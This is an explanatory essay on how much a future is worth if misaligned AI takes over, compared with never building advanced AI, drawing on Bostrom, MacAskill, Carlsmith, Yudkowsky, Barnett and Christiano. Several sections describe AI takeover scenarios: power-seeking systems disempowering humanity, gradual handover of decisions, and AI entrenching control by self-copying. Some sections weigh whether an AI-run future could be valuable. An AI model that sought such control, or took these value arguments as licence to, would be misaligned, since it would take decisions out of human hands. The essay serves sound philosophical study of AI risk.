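# What the future is worth if AI goes wrong, and if advanced AI is never built

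## The question and the futures being compared

Advanced AI is AI that outperforms humans at almost all intellectual work. Many of the people who study it think that it could make humanity far richer, and also that it could kill everyone or take the future out of human hands for good. A short calculation is a common way to weigh one prospect against the other. Say that AI goes wrong with probability p and goes well with probability 1 − p. Give the good outcome a value of 1 and the bad outcome a value of 0. Building advanced AI is then worth

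(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

so that a 20% chance of failure leaves 0.8. This figure is an expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £100 has an expected value of £10 in the same sense, although no holder ever collects £10.

A value of 0.8 is not enough to decide whether to build advanced AI, because building is a bad bet if a world without it would be worth 0.9 and a good one if that world would be worth 0.5. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) therefore compares the expected welfare of building AI, W, with W_0, the welfare of a world without it. The paper assigns a welfare of 0 to misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) and W_A to successful AI, so W = p·0 + (1 − p)·W_A. In its analysis, a benevolent planner deciding for humankind would pay a great deal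 to lower p, and may prefer not to build AI if the risk of extinction cannot fall to zero. This conclusion changes only if well-being can rise without limit as people grow richer, because the expected gains from success can then outweigh the expected loss from extinction.

Two numbers in this comparison are judgements of value, and neither is obvious. One is the 0 assigned to failed AI. The other is the value of the comparison option, which is what building AI is judged against, such as never building it or building it later.

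### The possible futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sorted long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction mostly covers futures in which humans die out without any meaningful successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds, without end. This would need an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but always too weak to cause human extinction, and Bostrom expects that even a cycle lasting many millennia would eventually stop. On a plateau, technology levels off permanently, either near today's level or somewhat above it, and he considers both versions unlikely. Posthumanity begins with at least one very large change in the human condition, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years.

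These families describe how far technology gets, and Bostrom warns that a higher line on his charts need not mean a better future. For example, misaligned AI systems that mastered every technology but produced nothing of value would be near the top of the charts.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys all or nearly all of the value the future could have had, whether or not humanity goes extinct. A nuclear war would be one if the survivors never rebuilt industry, but not if they fully recovered four centuries later, however many people the war killed.

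Bostrom's second classification, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers only existential catastrophes. It divides them into four classes according to whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably defective. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

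| Future | What happens | Bostrom's class (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| AI success | People build advanced AI, it does what they intended, and civilisation goes far beyond its present level | None |
| Misaligned AI takeover without survivors | AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control, and humans die out | Human extinction or flawed realisation |
| Misaligned AI takeover with survivors | AI systems gain the same control, and humans live on without power | Usually flawed realisation |
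| Extinction from other causes | A pandemic, a war or an asteroid kills everyone | Human extinction |
| Recoverable collapse | The world loses its industry, its large-scale organisation and most of its people, and later generations rebuild | None |
| Permanent collapse | The same losses occur, and no industrial civilisation ever recovers, or every recovery fails again | Permanent stagnation |
| Plateau | Civilisation survives and never advances far beyond its present level | Permanent stagnation |

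The entries for takeover are an inference, because Bostrom's scheme has no separate class for it. The class a takeover falls into depends on what the AI systems do afterward and whether they count as successors of humanity.

An AI takeover could involve many competing systems rather than a single machine that rules the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that such systems could still leave nearly all humans permanently without power, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human institution governs the planet. A takeover could also happen gradually, without an initial disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people handing over one important decision after another until they have no realistic way of taking the decisions back. Those people might still be alive and even prosperous. The paper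 therefore treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, which can overlap but need separate arguments. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not establish any of them.

The two kinds of collapse differ in what happens afterwards. Bostrom imagines a virus that kills everyone it infects, at least 95% of humanity, while a few groups quarantine themselves in time. For the people involved, hardly anything could be worse, but humanity could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the recovered civilisation would not have to resemble today's. It would need enough capacity for a viable human future.

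Nobody living through such an event could be certain whether it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes this point about a dictatorship that takes over the whole world. If an existential catastrophe means an actual loss of value, then whatever chance there is that the dictatorship will fall is also the chance that its rise was not an existential catastrophe. The survivors of a collapse would face similar uncertainty for centuries. Partly for this reason, Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the fraction and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. At 50%, an existential catastrophe could leave almost half of the expected value intact, so calling failed AI an existential catastrophe in this looser sense does not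 show that the future after it should be valued at zero.

### Background risk and transition risk

The futures in the table result from two kinds of danger. Background risk is the chance per year of extinction or collapse from causes other than advanced AI, such as engineered pandemics, while advanced AI is absent. Transition risk is the one-off chance that introducing advanced AI ends in catastrophe, such as a 10% chance that the first superhuman AI seizes control. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on how much AI risk humanity could rationally accept, traces the distinction to Bostrom, who wrote of "step risk", and takes the name "transition risk" from the philosopher Toby Ord.

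Background risk accumulates over time. If the chance of catastrophe is b each year, the chance of avoiding one for T years is (1 − b)^T. At 0.1% a year, civilisation has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A one-time transition risk of 10% equals about 105 years of that background risk.

This gives a possible reason to gamble on AI. Bostrom observed in 2009 that technologies that create new dangers can also reduce others, and that a superintelligence would exceed human brains in practically every intellectual task, including strategy and science. Someone might accept the transition risk if successful AI would remove most of the background risk. If AI would leave the background risk unchanged, the case for building it has to rest on its other benefits. The arithmetic does not determine how large the background risk is or how much of it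 is permanent.

### Whose interests count

People who agree on how likely each future is can still disagree about how much each is worth. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist regardless of the outcome count, while on an impersonal view, people who might come to exist count too. If extinction next year prevented a thousand further generations, those missing lives could be most of the loss on an impersonal view, but on a person-affecting view the loss is only what happens to the people who die.

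Greaves illustrates this with totalism, the best-known impersonal view. Totalists measure the goodness of a world's welfare by adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, which readily leads to the conclusion that early extinction would be enormously bad. The implications of a person-affecting view are less clear. Greaves also mentions views that give strong priority to preventing suffering, whose holders are less likely to regard extinction as bad. The choice of moral view therefore affects both the value of failed AI and the value of the alternative.

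Never building advanced AI can look much worse when judged by its effects on people alive now. Bostrom (2026) takes this person-affecting stance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player stakes a life for nothing. If medicine stays near its present level, everyone alive now will eventually die, so the benefit to them of never building AI is limited, however well civilisation does in later centuries. He argues that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In a note to the online version, he explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out for length, and he warns that the paper omits factors that matter to an overall verdict.

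In sharp contrast, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model might leave AI unbuilt. The two models differ in several respects, so the moral view alone may not explain the different conclusions. But a long future without AI can have immense value on an impersonal view and hardly any on a person-affecting one.

### Two questions in one calculation

Discussions of AI risk often fail to separate the value of a future in which AI goes wrong from the value of the alternative. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, describes a prevailing approach that treats both human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as futures of roughly zero value. A simplified model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) likewise counts only the value of the future if humanity survives, multiplied by the chance of surviving. Carlsmith is more careful about the step from takeover to lost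 value. The fifth of the six premises in his argument for concern about AI is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He accepts the sixth, but because he lists it separately, a reader can accept that a takeover would happen and still dispute how much value would be lost.

A little algebra keeps the questions apart. On a scale with extinction at 0 and AI success at 1, let F be the value of a future in which AI has failed, and N the value of the comparison option. Building advanced AI then beats the comparison option by

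(1 − p)(1 − N) − p(N − F).

The first term is the gain if AI succeeds, multiplied by the chance of success, and the second is the loss if AI fails, multiplied by the chance of failure. Suppose p = 0.2 and F = 0. If the alternative is excellent, with N = 0.9, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.18, so building AI is worse by 0.1. If the alternative is nearly worthless, with N = 0.1, they are 0.72 and 0.02, so building AI is better by 0.7. Failed AI is worth 0 in both cases, but the loss from failure falls from 0.9 to 0.1 because the alternative is worth less.

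The opposite combination is just as coherent. Someone might think that misaligned AI would create something of value, with F = 0.3, and that humanity would do very well without AI, with N = 0.9. At p = 0.2, building is still worse than not building, by 0.04. If F is below zero because the failed future contains terrible suffering, the loss from failure remains large even when a future without AI is worth nothing.

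If somebody is going to build advanced AI regardless, N also doesn't affect the value of safety work. Lowering p by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × (1 − F) to the expected value. Someone who thinks civilisation is doomed without AI therefore has as much reason to make that AI safe as someone who thinks civilisation would flourish without it.

People seldom state their N. In an online comment on proposals to pause or stop AI development, Ben Millwood suggested that some people who take AI's dangers seriously but work on making it more capable may be motivated by the belief that civilisation will probably collapse without it. Because they treat this belief as background and seldom discuss it, he wrote, they may not notice how far they disagree with others or how much the disagreement matters. He had in mind a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects a bleak future if AI never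 comes. This was a tentative guess about motives, and Millwood gave no figures for how many people reason this way. The guess is plausible, though, because two people in the example above who both put p at 20% and F at zero can reach opposite conclusions by assuming different values of N, even if neither mentions it.

His comment covered pausing as well as stopping, and these need different values of N. Never building advanced AI gives up AI success altogether, while a ten-year pause gives up only ten years of it and, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe before the pause ends. Someone could be nearly certain that civilisation will eventually collapse without advanced AI and still favour the pause, if it lowered the transition risk by more than about one percentage point.

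## What zero means in an expected-value calculation

Authors use zeros in expected-value calculations, such as the 0 for AI going wrong in (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, for three purposes. A zero can be the zero point of a scale, which is the outcome someone has chosen to count from, just as the Celsius scale counts from the freezing point of water. It can mark the comparison option, so that a gain of zero means "no better than the alternative". It can also express a judgement that an outcome is worth almost nothing beside the best one, and only this third use makes a claim about how good a future would be.

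### Moving the scale and changing an outcome

Suppose a planner can build advanced AI, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, or choose an alternative that is certain to be worth 0.82.

| Change | AI success | Failed AI | Alternative | Expected value of building | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Alternative |
| Add 5 to every outcome | 6 | 5 | 5.82 | 5.80 | Alternative |
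| Multiply every outcome by 100, then subtract 50 | 50 | −50 | 32 | 30 | Alternative |
| Raise failed AI alone to 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | Building |

Adding a constant to the value of every outcome adds the same constant to the expected value of every option, because the probabilities in each option sum to 1. Multiplying every outcome's value by the same positive number multiplies the gaps between options by that number. Neither change can reverse a ranking, and mathematicians call any combination of the two a positive affine transformation. In the third row, failed AI has a value of −50, although the planner is no more pessimistic about it than before. In the last row, the planner has changed how they value one outcome relative to the others, and this reverses the decision.

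If success and failure were the only outcomes, we could set one to 1 and the other to 0 without making a judgement, but placing a third outcome on that scale requires a judgement. If extinction is already at 0, giving a misaligned AI takeover a value of 0 means that it is exactly as bad as extinction, which could be false. Greaves avoids needing a special zero point by working with differences. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly, so the fraction of it that a catastrophe would destroy doesn't depend on the scale.

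Measuring outcomes relative to the comparison option also only shifts the scale. Subtracting 0.82 from every outcome in the first row makes the alternative 0, success 0.18, failure −0.82 and building −0.02. The alternative is still an excellent future. Someone who thought its new value of 0 meant it was worthless, and compared that 0 with building's original value of 0.80, would conclude that building was better by 0.8 when it is worse by 0.02.

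### Surviving times flourishing

William MacAskill and Philip Trammell derive a zero for failure step by step in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the source of the simplified survival model mentioned earlier. They measure value by how much better or worse the universe is because of intelligent life that began on Earth. This definition needs correcting if alien civilisations would otherwise use the same resources. They set the value of the total extinction of Earth-originating life at 0 and the value of the best feasible long-run outcomes at 1.

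They begin by splitting the expected value of an action into its effects before 2100 and its effects afterwards, and they set the earlier effects aside. This step relies on longtermism, the view that what matters most about the most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future. The expected value of the future then has two parts:

EV = P(survival) × EV(future given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future given no survival)

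"No survival" means that something has happened by 2100 to lock civilisation into a future worth 0, so the second product is 0 by definition.

Civilisation also has to survive the centuries after 2100, for perhaps a billion years. If nearly all the value lies in the distant future, a civilisation that gets through this century and dies out later adds almost nothing. That leaves

EV ≈ P(survival this century) × P(survival later, given survival this century) × EV(future given both)

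MacAskill and Trammell assume that present actions cannot change the middle factor. It multiplies every option by the same number, so they can divide by it without disturbing the ranking. They call the remaining probability Surviving, or S, and the remaining expected value Flourishing, or F:

EV ≈ S × F

Here, F is the value of the future if civilisation survives. The earlier formula for building AI used F for the value of failed AI, which is written as V from here on.

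The derivation so far works only for failures worth exactly 0, and few failures short of extinction would be. MacAskill and Trammell think that, from many moral perspectives, a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to have no value at all. If surviving meant avoiding only exact zeros, work to prevent such takeovers would count as improving F, along with almost everything else that longtermists now do. They therefore replace survival with "survival*", which means nothing has happened to essentially guarantee a near-zero future. A near-zero future has a value between −0.001 and 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the value of the future at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over how good the future will be. A future can in principle be worth more than 1.

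In a footnote, the *Supplement* concedes that this repair can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive while others only lower F. It considers separating human-controlled futures from the rest instead, but finds the boundary very blurry. The simplification would also have failed, because the *Supplement* does not put the expected value of the future after a loss of human control this century close to 0. It even says that some people should be working to raise that value. Risks of astronomical suffering also affect F, so a future can count as survival and still be far worse than extinction.

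MacAskill and Trammell sort futures by value and count those near zero as failures, so the model cannot show that an AI takeover is worth nothing. Someone who starts from an event, such as misaligned AI taking control with 20% probability, and assigns it a value of 0 still has to show that the event leads to a near-zero future.

### When a small value matters

The authors' illustrative numbers are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which give an expected value of 0.08. Adding one percentage point to S raises this by 0.001, to 0.081, while adding one to F raises it by 0.008, to 0.088. Removing the whole 20% risk of failure would add 0.02, and MacAskill notes that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do just as much good.

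Now let the 20% be the chance of an AI takeover, and let the future after it be worth V:

EV = S × F + (1 − S) × V

One more percentage point of S then adds 0.01 × (F − V). If V is 0.05, this raises the expected value from 0.09 to 0.0905, a gain of 0.0005. Preventing a takeover is then half as valuable as it was when V was zero, because 0.05, though small compared with the best feasible future, is half of the 0.1 expected from survival. If V were 0.1, preventing a takeover would add nothing.

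This effect is hard to see in the simple calculation at the start because AI success is given a value of 1 there. A V of 0.05 then reduces the benefit of preventing failure by only 5%, but if success is worth 0.1, the same V reduces it by 50%. How much a small V matters depends on how good the future would be without a takeover.

On MacAskill and Trammell's strict definition, a takeover that leaves a future worth 0.05 counts as survival, because 0.05 is fifty times the limit for a near-zero future. If takeover were the only threat, S would be 1 and F would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, so the total would still be 0.09. Preventing the takeover would then count as work on flourishing, but it would be worth as much as before.

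A future in the near-zero band can still matter a little. A value of 0.001 is 1% of F when F is 0.1, but 10% when F is 0.01. MacAskill and Trammell include F = 0.01, with S = 0.99, in their range of reasonable estimates. In that case, rounding a failure worth 0.001 down to 0 raises the calculated value of one more percentage point of S from 0.00009 to 0.0001. An error of a tenth would seldom change a decision when the other inputs are this uncertain. At F = 0.002, however, the same future would be worth half as much as survival.

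The F that matters for preventing a catastrophe may also be lower than the average F. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, and the expected F falls to 1.9%. If a takeover would leave a future worth 0.05 in either world, preventing it would lower the expected value from 0.05 to 0.019. They chose stark numbers to illustrate the effect, and they acknowledge that a correlation could run the other way. For instance, if computing power can yield far more intelligence than people now realise, both the risk of takeover and the value of a good future could be higher. They think the effect in their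 example is stronger but call the matter debatable.

A future can be worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible one without being worthless or bad for the people in it. MacAskill suggests that the gap between today's world and the utopia most people would describe could be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible future. If the best feasible future were more than a thousand times as valuable as the utopia, the utopia would count as near-zero.

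### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Rounding failures to zero would do little harm if every future were either excellent or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Guive Assadi examine this assumption, which they call Dichotomy, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Under Dichotomy, the possible values of the difference that human-originating life makes to the value of the universe form two strong clusters, one low or near zero and one high. Values between the clusters are very unlikely, and no action can move an outcome outside them.

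Their target is a rule of thumb that Bostrom named Maxipok: in pursuing the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. To test the rule, they compare each action with a baseline action in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if the world avoids one. Choosing action x over the baseline b then changes the expected value by

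(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term, the existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, the trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The baseline has an impact of zero however good it is, because impact is the difference from the baseline. The formula also gives catastrophe a value of zero. If a catastrophe left a future worth V whichever action someone took, the first term would be (P_x − P_b) × (K_b − V).

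MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following Maxipok means choosing the worse of two options. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Someone following Maxipok would create the government. But if K_b is 1, the formula gives an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so creating the government lowers the expected value by 0.04.

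Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously. Dichotomy is a precise version of the first condition. If it holds, and if actions can shift probability between the two groups while differences within each group are tiny compared with the difference between them, then almost all the good anyone can do for the long-term future comes from preventing catastrophes.

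The value of futures in which AI goes wrong depends mainly on the lower cluster. The S × F model allows successful futures to vary enormously in value while every takeover is almost worthless. But assigning zero to every failure is safe only if everything counted as a failure leads to the lower cluster and that cluster lies close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi discuss three arguments for Dichotomy, each of which gives a different reason to expect few futures between the clusters.

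#### Convergence on the best future

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to reach perhaps 1% of the possible value would go on to reach perhaps 90%, while those below that starting level would drift towards zero. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets others escape. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "near-best" if it reaches at least 90% of the possible value.

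One reply uses the example of an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world. The dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. The resulting society could then have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted. For the same reason, it would be hard to assign a single value to every takeover by AI systems with permanent control.

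An economic version of the convergence argument assumes that future people will be very rich. Their utility might be U = f(x) + g(y), where f(x) is the benefit from spending on themselves, which levels off, and g(y) is the benefit from moral spending, which keeps growing roughly in proportion to the amount spent. Once they were rich enough, even people with a weak desire to do good would devote nearly all further resources to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy, such as living as long as possible or collecting cosmic resources for their own sake. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand also has no limit. Moral spending can also go to mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

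This seems a weak basis for Dichotomy, because those in control would have to find out what is good, care about it and be free to act on it. If any of these conditions failed, the future could have intermediate value.

#### A ceiling on value

Another defence puts an upper limit on how good a world can be. Additional welfare would still count, but it would matter less as the total approached the limit. If the limit were low, most civilisations that survived would come close to it, and the main alternative to such a future would be early extinction.

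The idea of a ceiling on value has some intuitive force. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live as they like, without war or environmental destruction. Intuitively, no better future would justify trading a guarantee of this one for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also prevents tiny chances of enormous payoffs from dominating every decision.

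But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to come near it and high enough that the present world is not already near it. A bounded view also makes the best action today depend on how much welfare exists elsewhere, even in ancient societies or distant civilisations. If that background is very large, human actions change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small change. The bounded view then supports much the same choices as an unbounded one, although it puts more weight on losses.

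The larger problem is that badness seems to have no floor. Ten solar systems full of beings in excruciating pain would plausibly be about ten times as bad as one. Futures could then be spread far below zero rather than clustered, so even with this defence some failures would have a large negative value. MacAskill and Assadi add that there are roughly 10²² accessible star systems. If a common-sense utopia is already close to the ceiling, the worst feasible future is more than 10²² times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. Even a probability slightly above one in 10²² of that worst future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would overturn Maxipok.

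#### The best uses of resources

The remaining argument allows for unlimited value and for civilisations that never converge. According to "Extremity of the Best", the most efficient uses of resources produce far more value than almost all other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever yields the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". A civilisation that made anything else would be nearly worthless compared with one that made valorium. To make the claim testable, they set aside harmful and near-best uses and ask whether the other likely uses average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

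This argument offers the most direct support for assigning zero value to a future after AI takeover, since AI systems with unintended goals might never aim at valorium. However, the authors warn against concluding that nearly all *likely* uses of resources are worthless just because nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

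The evidence on whether some human experiences are vastly better than others is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. If this held for all kinds of pleasure, extreme differences in value would be less likely, although a newborn child could still bring vastly more joy than ice cream.

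MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. They expect readers to prefer the guarantee or to be unsure, which suggests that people do not believe the best possible experiences are a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may simply be unable to imagine such experiences, and human brains did not evolve to maximize happiness. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that agnosticism is the right attitude. The survey does little to settle whether the best possible experiences are a thousand times better, because a factor of two between someone's two strongest experiences is compatible with either answer.

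### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if one of these arguments is correct, the future could have an intermediate value, because different groups might divide the resources of space among themselves. If only valorium had much value and its makers controlled 30% of the resources, the future would be worth about 0.3. Present actions might change that share and therefore the future's value. Similarly, a takeover that left humans with a small but lasting share could be worth much more than 0.001.

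The other objection is uncertainty, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes as perhaps the deepest problem for Dichotomy. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a two-cluster distribution and a 50% chance to a smoothly spread one should expect a mixture, with plenty of probability in the middle. A defender could answer that the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy were true, so that possibility should dominate the calculation. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this depends on comparing amounts of value across different moral theories, which philosophers have no agreed method for doing. The defender's reasoning would also give increasing weight to more extreme theories, until the expected value of the best use of resources had no finite limit.

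MacAskill and Assadi consider one defence of Maxipok that doesn't depend on Dichotomy, namely that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. This defence would undermine assigning zero value to an AI takeover, because AI systems that replaced humanity would still carry on a civilisation of human origin, and the long-run future could recover its value once the effects of the takeover faded. MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise because advanced AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against backups, and because distant star systems might be so easy to defend that the first division of space became permanent. They think an effectively irreversible outcome of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

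Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting online on their argument, objected that they had chosen a particularly strong form of Maxipok and so needed an equally strong form of Dichotomy, which he also found implausible. He has more sympathy for a weaker version, in which most of the things that could be locked in and that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. He stresses "most" and accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

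Cotton-Barratt's version would justify treating the value of many failed futures as roughly zero. If a failed future has between 0% and 10% of the value of the future it replaces, counting it as 0 overstates the benefit of preventing it by at most about 11%. His claim covers most lock-ins but not all, so anyone who applies it to AI takeover still needs a reason to think takeover is not an exception.

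## Whether a future run by misaligned AI would be worth almost nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, wrote the best-known statement of the view that a misaligned takeover would leave almost nothing of value, *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will be dull and nearly worthless unless the goals that shape it have inherited human morals reliably and in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals. The resulting world doesn't have to be familiar. He expects success to look like a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects nobody alive could understand, and he would welcome it.

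### Fragile value

Yudkowsky argues that value depends on many features at once, and that losing just one can make a world worthless. He says these features come from the particular history of human evolution, so a mind doesn't acquire them merely by being intelligent. In his view, an AI that lacked one would have no reason to add it, because it would judge the change by the goals it already had. A sufficiently powerful AI would also use everything within reach to pursue its goals, leaving little room for anything good to arise by accident.

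He uses imaginary minds to show the danger of leaving out one part of human values. One has almost every human value except the dislike of repetition, and it spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match reality, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He is unsure whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

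Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not get bored the way humans do, because curiosity is useful only up to a point. Someone facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts should try several and then keep playing the best one. Most goal-driven AIs would likewise explore for as long as it served their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. Humans also want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution.

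How much value a world loses when a feature is missing depends on how the features combine. Suppose four features each have a score from 0 to 1. A world with three perfect scores and one zero is worth nothing if its value is the product of the scores, but 0.75 if its value is their average. Yudkowsky's argument works only if value is close to the product, at least for the most important features, and some moral views are incompatible with that. A totalist who cares only about pleasure would regard endless replays of the best possible experience as nearly ideal. The thought experiments may persuade many people that such a future would be bleak, but the claim that it would be no better than an empty universe is stronger.

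The theoretical worry is that two goals can agree in ordinary circumstances but diverge widely when a powerful agent pushes one of them to an extreme. Carlsmith points out in later essays that, without further assumptions, this worry also applies to two people whose values differ slightly. A future optimised for someone else's morality might then be almost worthless by your standards too. In that case, fragility would lower the value of many futures under human control as well as those under AI control, and preventing a takeover would gain less than the argument first suggests.

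### Three kinds of AI successor

In the standard example, AIs without any experiences turn all available matter into paperclips. Yudkowsky's premises all hold in this case. This future is worth zero on any view where value depends on the lives of beings who can feel or want things, apart from what happens to the people killed and any aliens displaced. A few people would still prefer it to plain extinction because the paperclips would be a lasting mark of human civilisation, even though nobody would be there to see them.

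Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, changes the example to a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who get real satisfaction from their work. Their goal is arbitrary, but so is a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch, and we don't usually dismiss the owner's pleasure because watches are unimportant. If satisfaction is what matters, the paperclip makers' civilisation could have a great deal of value. Someone who measures value as a product of scores could still put it near zero, since it might contain no friendship, discovery or variety.

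Nobody knows whether AIs that took over would be conscious. Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in minds that are complex enough. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. He adds that most theories of consciousness focus on how a mind processes information and give little weight to biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when many specialised parts of the mind can use it at once, a condition that software might be able to meet.

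The octopus is limited evidence about machines, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that evolved to keep a body alive. If consciousness depends on some part of animal minds other than the ability to pursue goals, a machine could pursue goals without being conscious. A reader of Barnett's post suggested that many people expect AI to have no inner life because they think of intelligence as pure optimisation, though the reader thought this picture was probably wrong. Theories of consciousness are too unsettled to justify confidence that an AI-run future would be worth nothing for lack of experience, or that trillions of AIs would be enjoying themselves.

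AIs might also keep much of what they learned from human data. Developers first train large models mostly on human writing, and Barnett expects the models' preferences to resemble those in the writing without matching them exactly. Such AIs might value knowledge or friendship in some form, which weakens the premise that machines cannot acquire human values. Barnett concedes that an AI can learn a human concept without wanting what people want, just as someone can understand greed without being greedy.

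How much partly human values would be worth again depends on how the features combine. If each of the four scores 0.5, averaging the scores would mean the AI realises half of what is possible, while multiplying them would mean it realises a sixteenth, which is still far from nothing.

### Value on purpose and value by accident

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say that letting misaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building them. He added that further thought could lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. On a scale where extinction is 0 and AI success is 1, his guess puts V at about 0.25, so preventing a takeover would be worth a quarter less than if V were 0.

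Christiano doesn't think people should simply trust their AI descendants. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to children, as optimists tend to do. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some distorted remnant of it, and it is far from obvious that this would be good. He also separates whether an AI can be wronged from whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still be a terrible ruler, and people who start by arguing for kindness can end up arguing that we should give AI control of the universe.

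He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. The gamble is worth 0.9 on the same scale, so a good successor has to be nearly as valuable as an aligned AI. Many AIs could fail this test and still leave a future worth far more than zero.

To show that some misaligned AIs could be good successors, Christiano describes a plan he calls completely insane. People would simulate an Earth-like planet until evolution produced a civilisation, check whether its members would be generous to others in the same position, and then give them control of the real world. Small differences from our own case, such as a slightly larger planet, would probably matter little morally. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap universes, which seems better than all of them running a 10% risk of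 extinction. The obvious objection is that the simulated people would be good successors because they shared much of what we value. If so, the example shows that an AI's values can be good even if humans didn't choose them, but it gives no reason to expect good values in AIs built with current methods.

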